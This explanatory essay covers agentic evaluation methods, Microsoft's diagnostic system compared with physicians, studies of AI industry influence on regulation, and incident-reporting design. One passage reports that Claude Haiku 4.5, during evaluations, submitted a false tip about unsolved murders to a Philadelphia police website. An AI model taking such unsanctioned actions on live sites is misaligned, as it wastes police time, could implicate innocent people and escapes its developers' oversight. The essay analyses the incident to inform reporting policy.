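Human comparisons are harder to arrange when a test requires action. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* (Wei, Guth and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic evaluations as those with complex tasks that require interaction with an environment, unlike question-and-answer tests of knowledge. The paper, a work in progress, surveys methodological problems with the validity, reliability, replicability and efficiency of these evaluations and discusses what they mean for AI governance. For the mock shop, the questions are whether success there predicts success in real shops, whether the agent gets similar results on repeated runs, whether another team could reproduce them, and whether the test is affordable.

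Benchmarks can also score agents incorrectly. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that one well-known benchmark, τ-bench, counted empty responses as successes, and that another, SWE-bench Verified, had too few test cases to check agents' work properly. Such faults can make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, which has a particularly complex design, reduced overestimation by 33%.

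Adding a human baseline does not correct a faulty scoring rule. If an empty answer counts as a success, an agent that does nothing may score higher than a person who tries and fails.

### Physicians against Microsoft's diagnostic system

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI announced results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated medical cases by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives two more comparisons from the same study.

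| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The STREAM question about participants matters a good deal here because the physicians were generalists who each worked alone. In a hospital, a generalist with a difficult case would normally refer the patient or call a specialist, so on the hardest cases this baseline represents one doctor without the usual help. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes MAI-DxO as simulating a panel of clinical experts. A panel of human specialists would be a closer match, but the study did not include one. Readers would also want to know how many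 physicians took part, how experienced they were and how Microsoft recruited them.

The gap could also depend on whether the physicians saw all 304 cases and had as many chances as the system to ask questions and order tests. If they saw only a sample, the fair comparison is with the system's score on that sample.

Among the test conditions, access to references accounts for 14 points. An earlier version of the study reported a larger ratio between the system's accuracy and the physicians', partly because the physicians had no references. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that MAI-DxO solved 85% of the cases and 21 American and British generalists solved 19.9%, which Microsoft presented as four times better. Those doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. In the 2026 study, which allowed references, the system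 was a little over twice as accurate as the physicians. This smaller ratio is more informative about medical practice, where doctors can look things up. Time limits and pay could also matter, since a physician has less reason to persist with a simulated case than with a real patient.

The result is still impressive, because the system was well ahead under every condition, including on ordinary emergency cases, where a generalist is a more natural comparison. But the scores measure diagnosis in simulations, not treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would interact with MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians. If those physicians can consult specialists as they normally would, the comparison will be much closer to the choice a hospital faces.

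## Interviews and case studies on industry influence and incident reporting

Public documents rarely record how AI companies deal with lawmakers, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who follow AI policy closely. They asked which outcomes would amount to regulatory capture in the United States and how companies try to bring them about.

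### Influence and capture

The authors count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Suppose a company that runs shopping agents persuades a legislature to exempt purchases under €100 from a rule on keeping logs. If the exemption leaves shoppers unable to get their money back, it is capture. If it saves small firms some money and harms nobody, the company has influenced policy without capturing it. If legislators write the harmful exemption by mistake, with no company involved, it is bad policy but not capture.

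Most people in AI debates use the term "regulatory capture" more narrowly than Wei and colleagues do. They mean a pattern that the economist George Stigler described in 1971, in which established companies favour strict rules, such as licensing, because these keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also count rules that are too weak, selective enforcement and underfunded agencies.

Direct influence acts on policymakers, including legislators, agencies, courts and their staff. Indirect influence goes through other people, such as academics, journalists, auditors or the public, and leads to capture only if they in turn change policy. The paper lists 15 mechanisms of influence in all.

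Anyone who applies this definition has to decide what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Two people who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether a light rule is a case of capture if one of them cares more about innovation. The paper leaves this question open.

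### What the 17 interviews can show

Wei conducted 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society groups and funders, and four with European think tanks. Wei and the coauthors did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

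| Mechanism | Kind | Interviews | How interviewees said it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Direct | 15 | Companies warn that regulation would lose an AI race with China, or offer their own voluntary policies as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | Direct | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby at private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | Indirect | 10 | Companies fund research centres and supply computing power that universities lack |
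| Information management | Direct | 9 | Companies withhold details, for example about training data, and publicise flattering cases |
| Status | Direct | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives, some of whom dismiss outside experts as outdated |
| Media capture | Indirect | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and co-host events with news outlets |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about how much influence it had.

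The counts record how many interviews treated a mechanism as important. They don't measure how often companies use it or whether it has ever changed a law. The sample was small and not random, so the gap between 15 and 13 means little. Wei also showed interviewees a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have raised some of the counts. The low counts are more interesting for that reason. Only one interviewee discussed information overload (flooding officials with more material than they can assess), even though it was in the table. Procedural obstruction also came up only once, but few outsiders would see a company stalling a standards committee.

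Wei and his coauthors did not interview developers' current staff, so no interviewee had to defend an employer, but this also left out the people who know what a company was trying to achieve. The omission matters most for information management, because a company that publishes little, like many in the AI Agent Index, may have reasons unrelated to policy. Wei and his coauthors compared the interviews with public records where they could. They cite one analysis which found that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023.

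To reduce regulatory capture, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding universities, think tanks and auditors independently of industry. They also call for more disclosure of lobbying and stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry jobs. They want civil society groups to have a say before anyone drafts a bill, since the first draft settles much of the framing. They also suggest procedural safeguards, such as watchdogs and independent reviews of rules.

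The interviews give some reasons to expect only modest results. Most of the experts doubted transparency would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials' deference to high-status people. Hiring technical staff may also have side effects. The former congressional staffer said it sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, and companies have paid for some of these positions. The authors call their recommendations preliminary.

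### Capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a private forum where researchers shared articles, and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three global AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They defined 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances. As in Wei's interviews, framing was prominent. The most common narrative, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The articles also contained many cases of companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them contentiously, which the interviewees had discussed less.

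The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The coding also required considerable judgement. Two annotators read each of the 100 articles. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

Many of the 249 instances would count only as influence under the definition in Wei's paper, because a company can lobby or hype a product without changing any policy. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture, but they still urge policymakers and the public to treat it as an emergency. A count of news reports is not enough to support that. Wei and colleagues are more careful and warn against declaring US policy captured while the debate continues.

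### Capture as an argument against a central regulator

Some people who worry about capture conclude that governments should not create a central AI regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such an agency would know less than the companies it oversaw and would struggle not to defer to them, even without corruption. Other industries could also lobby it. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal document an AI system writes. Ball would instead have the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

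Ball says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, so he worries at least as much about these other interest groups. But companies can also capture private regulators, and some of Wei's interviewees already doubted that AI auditors were independent. Hadfield and Clark (2023) favour a similar system in *Regulatory Markets*, but concede that private regulators might help their clients, the AI companies, cheat on the government's goals. They reply that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. That is plausible, but the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a lax regulator, and Ball doubts that it would have the money or technology to regulate well itself.

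*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation and gaps in information make AI especially prone to regulatory capture, but that not all regulation is futile. Accusations of capture can also serve an industry's interests. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where such accusations helped legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire business.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would allow the federal government to block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a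 model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the companies they checked could pay them. The draft would also override some state laws, including laws on incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft read as though the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a different account from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill and that only a few congressional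 offices received the draft.

On either account, this was an attempt at influence. It combined advocacy with agenda-setting, since a ready-made text can become the starting point for negotiation. It was not capture, because no policy outcome followed. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws. On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company for the chief executive's proposals.

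If Congress passed the draft, anyone alleging capture would have to show that the law harmed the public and that Anthropic's influence was the reason. Critics could argue harm by citing Hashim's claim that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. They would also need evidence of what Congress would have done without Anthropic's influence, and interviews with the offices that received the draft might provide some.

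### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Chan and colleagues also included incident reporting in the infrastructure they proposed for agents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). It also considers what comes before an incident. A fault that makes a shopping agent misread quantities is a hazard, which becomes a situation once the deployer releases the agent to shoppers. A mistaken order for twelve pairs is a near miss if the user stops it before paying and a harm event if the payment goes through.

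In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), covers this and other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

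Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which the table applies to the false tip.

| Dimension | Options | The false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Developers could learn how the model came to use a live police site, while the police may want Anthropic to answer for it |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments | Anthropic or the police could report to a national body |
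| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and also rights if the police had pursued an innocent person |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | A near miss, unless wasted police time counts as harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A mandate could set a deadline for telling the police |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open if Anthropic reports, but an employee might want confidentiality |
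| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The national body could warn other developers or check what Anthropic had changed |

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have made Anthropic discover this one sooner. The police had the tip from the start but may have been unable to tell that an AI model had written it. An agent identifier might have helped them report the incident within days.

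In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If people report problems with AI products the same way, most complaints will go to deployers, and a regulator will hear about them only if deployers pass them on. This is one reason to collect reports from several groups.

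### Learning and accountability

To see how other fields had made these choices, Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with well-established reporting, so the comparison is more useful for deciding how to design a system than whether to have one. They did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, and they say that some lessons may not apply outside the United States.

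A reporting system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them. These goals conflict because they require different treatment of the person who reports. An engineer who notices a dangerous fault is more likely to describe it fully if the report can't lead to a fine or a lawsuit. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But a victim who wants compensation may need those same reports. Few systems pursue both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

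Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI. An AI agent's near misses may be harder to notice than a nurse's, since the agent could make thousands of purchases without anyone watching.

American aviation has the best-known system for learning from incidents. Pilots and other staff can voluntarily report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs it on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA has no power to punish airlines and removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the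 system.

The railways copied this system, again with NASA as the neutral operator, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI may be more like rail in this respect. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the technical information others would need to learn from an incident. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. An aviation incident usually concerns people in one industry, but a general-purpose model could cause harm in a bank, a hospital and a school.

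Voluntary reporting is also in tension with Wei's work on capture. The FAA built a highly collaborative relationship with the companies it regulates, and Wei and Heim worry that a similar relationship in AI could lead to capture. Officials who depend on voluntary reports have a reason to keep companies happy, and companies can choose what to tell them. Having another agency collect the reports would reduce the risk, because that agency has no rules to relax. The regulator would then need other sources of information for enforcement, such as mandatory reports.

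### Mandatory reporting

The paper's best numerical evidence for mandatory reporting is a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have deterred careless practices. The result is encouraging, but complaints are only a proxy for thefts, and a data breach is easier to define than most harms from AI.

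Companies look for gaps in the definition of a reportable incident. Some states did not require reports when the stolen data was encrypted, and Kesari found that companies there failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A definition that is too broad gives officials more reports than they can read. Duplication is also a problem, since 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity, some of which overlap.

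The longer version of Wei and Heim's paper lists only China and the EU as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The conference version adds California and South Korea as of November 2025. California passed its law between those dates, in September, but South Korea had passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, so timing can't explain its absence from the longer version.

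- China has required providers of generative AI since August 2023 to give users a way to report problems. Providers must also report illegal content to the government, which is a different aim from learning about accidents.
- The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. They can submit an incomplete report first and add details later. Article 55 has a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *MARLA* (2026) lists an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, so older accounts of the Act's duties and dates may no longer be right.
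- California requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and its law also creates a channel for reports from the public.
- South Korea requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results to the science ministry. Whether this is a duty to report each incident is a matter of interpretation, which may be why the two lists differ.

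The European and Californian rules mainly cover serious events and would probably not apply to the false tip. For near misses like that one, outsiders still depend on the company to notice what happened and choose to tell them.
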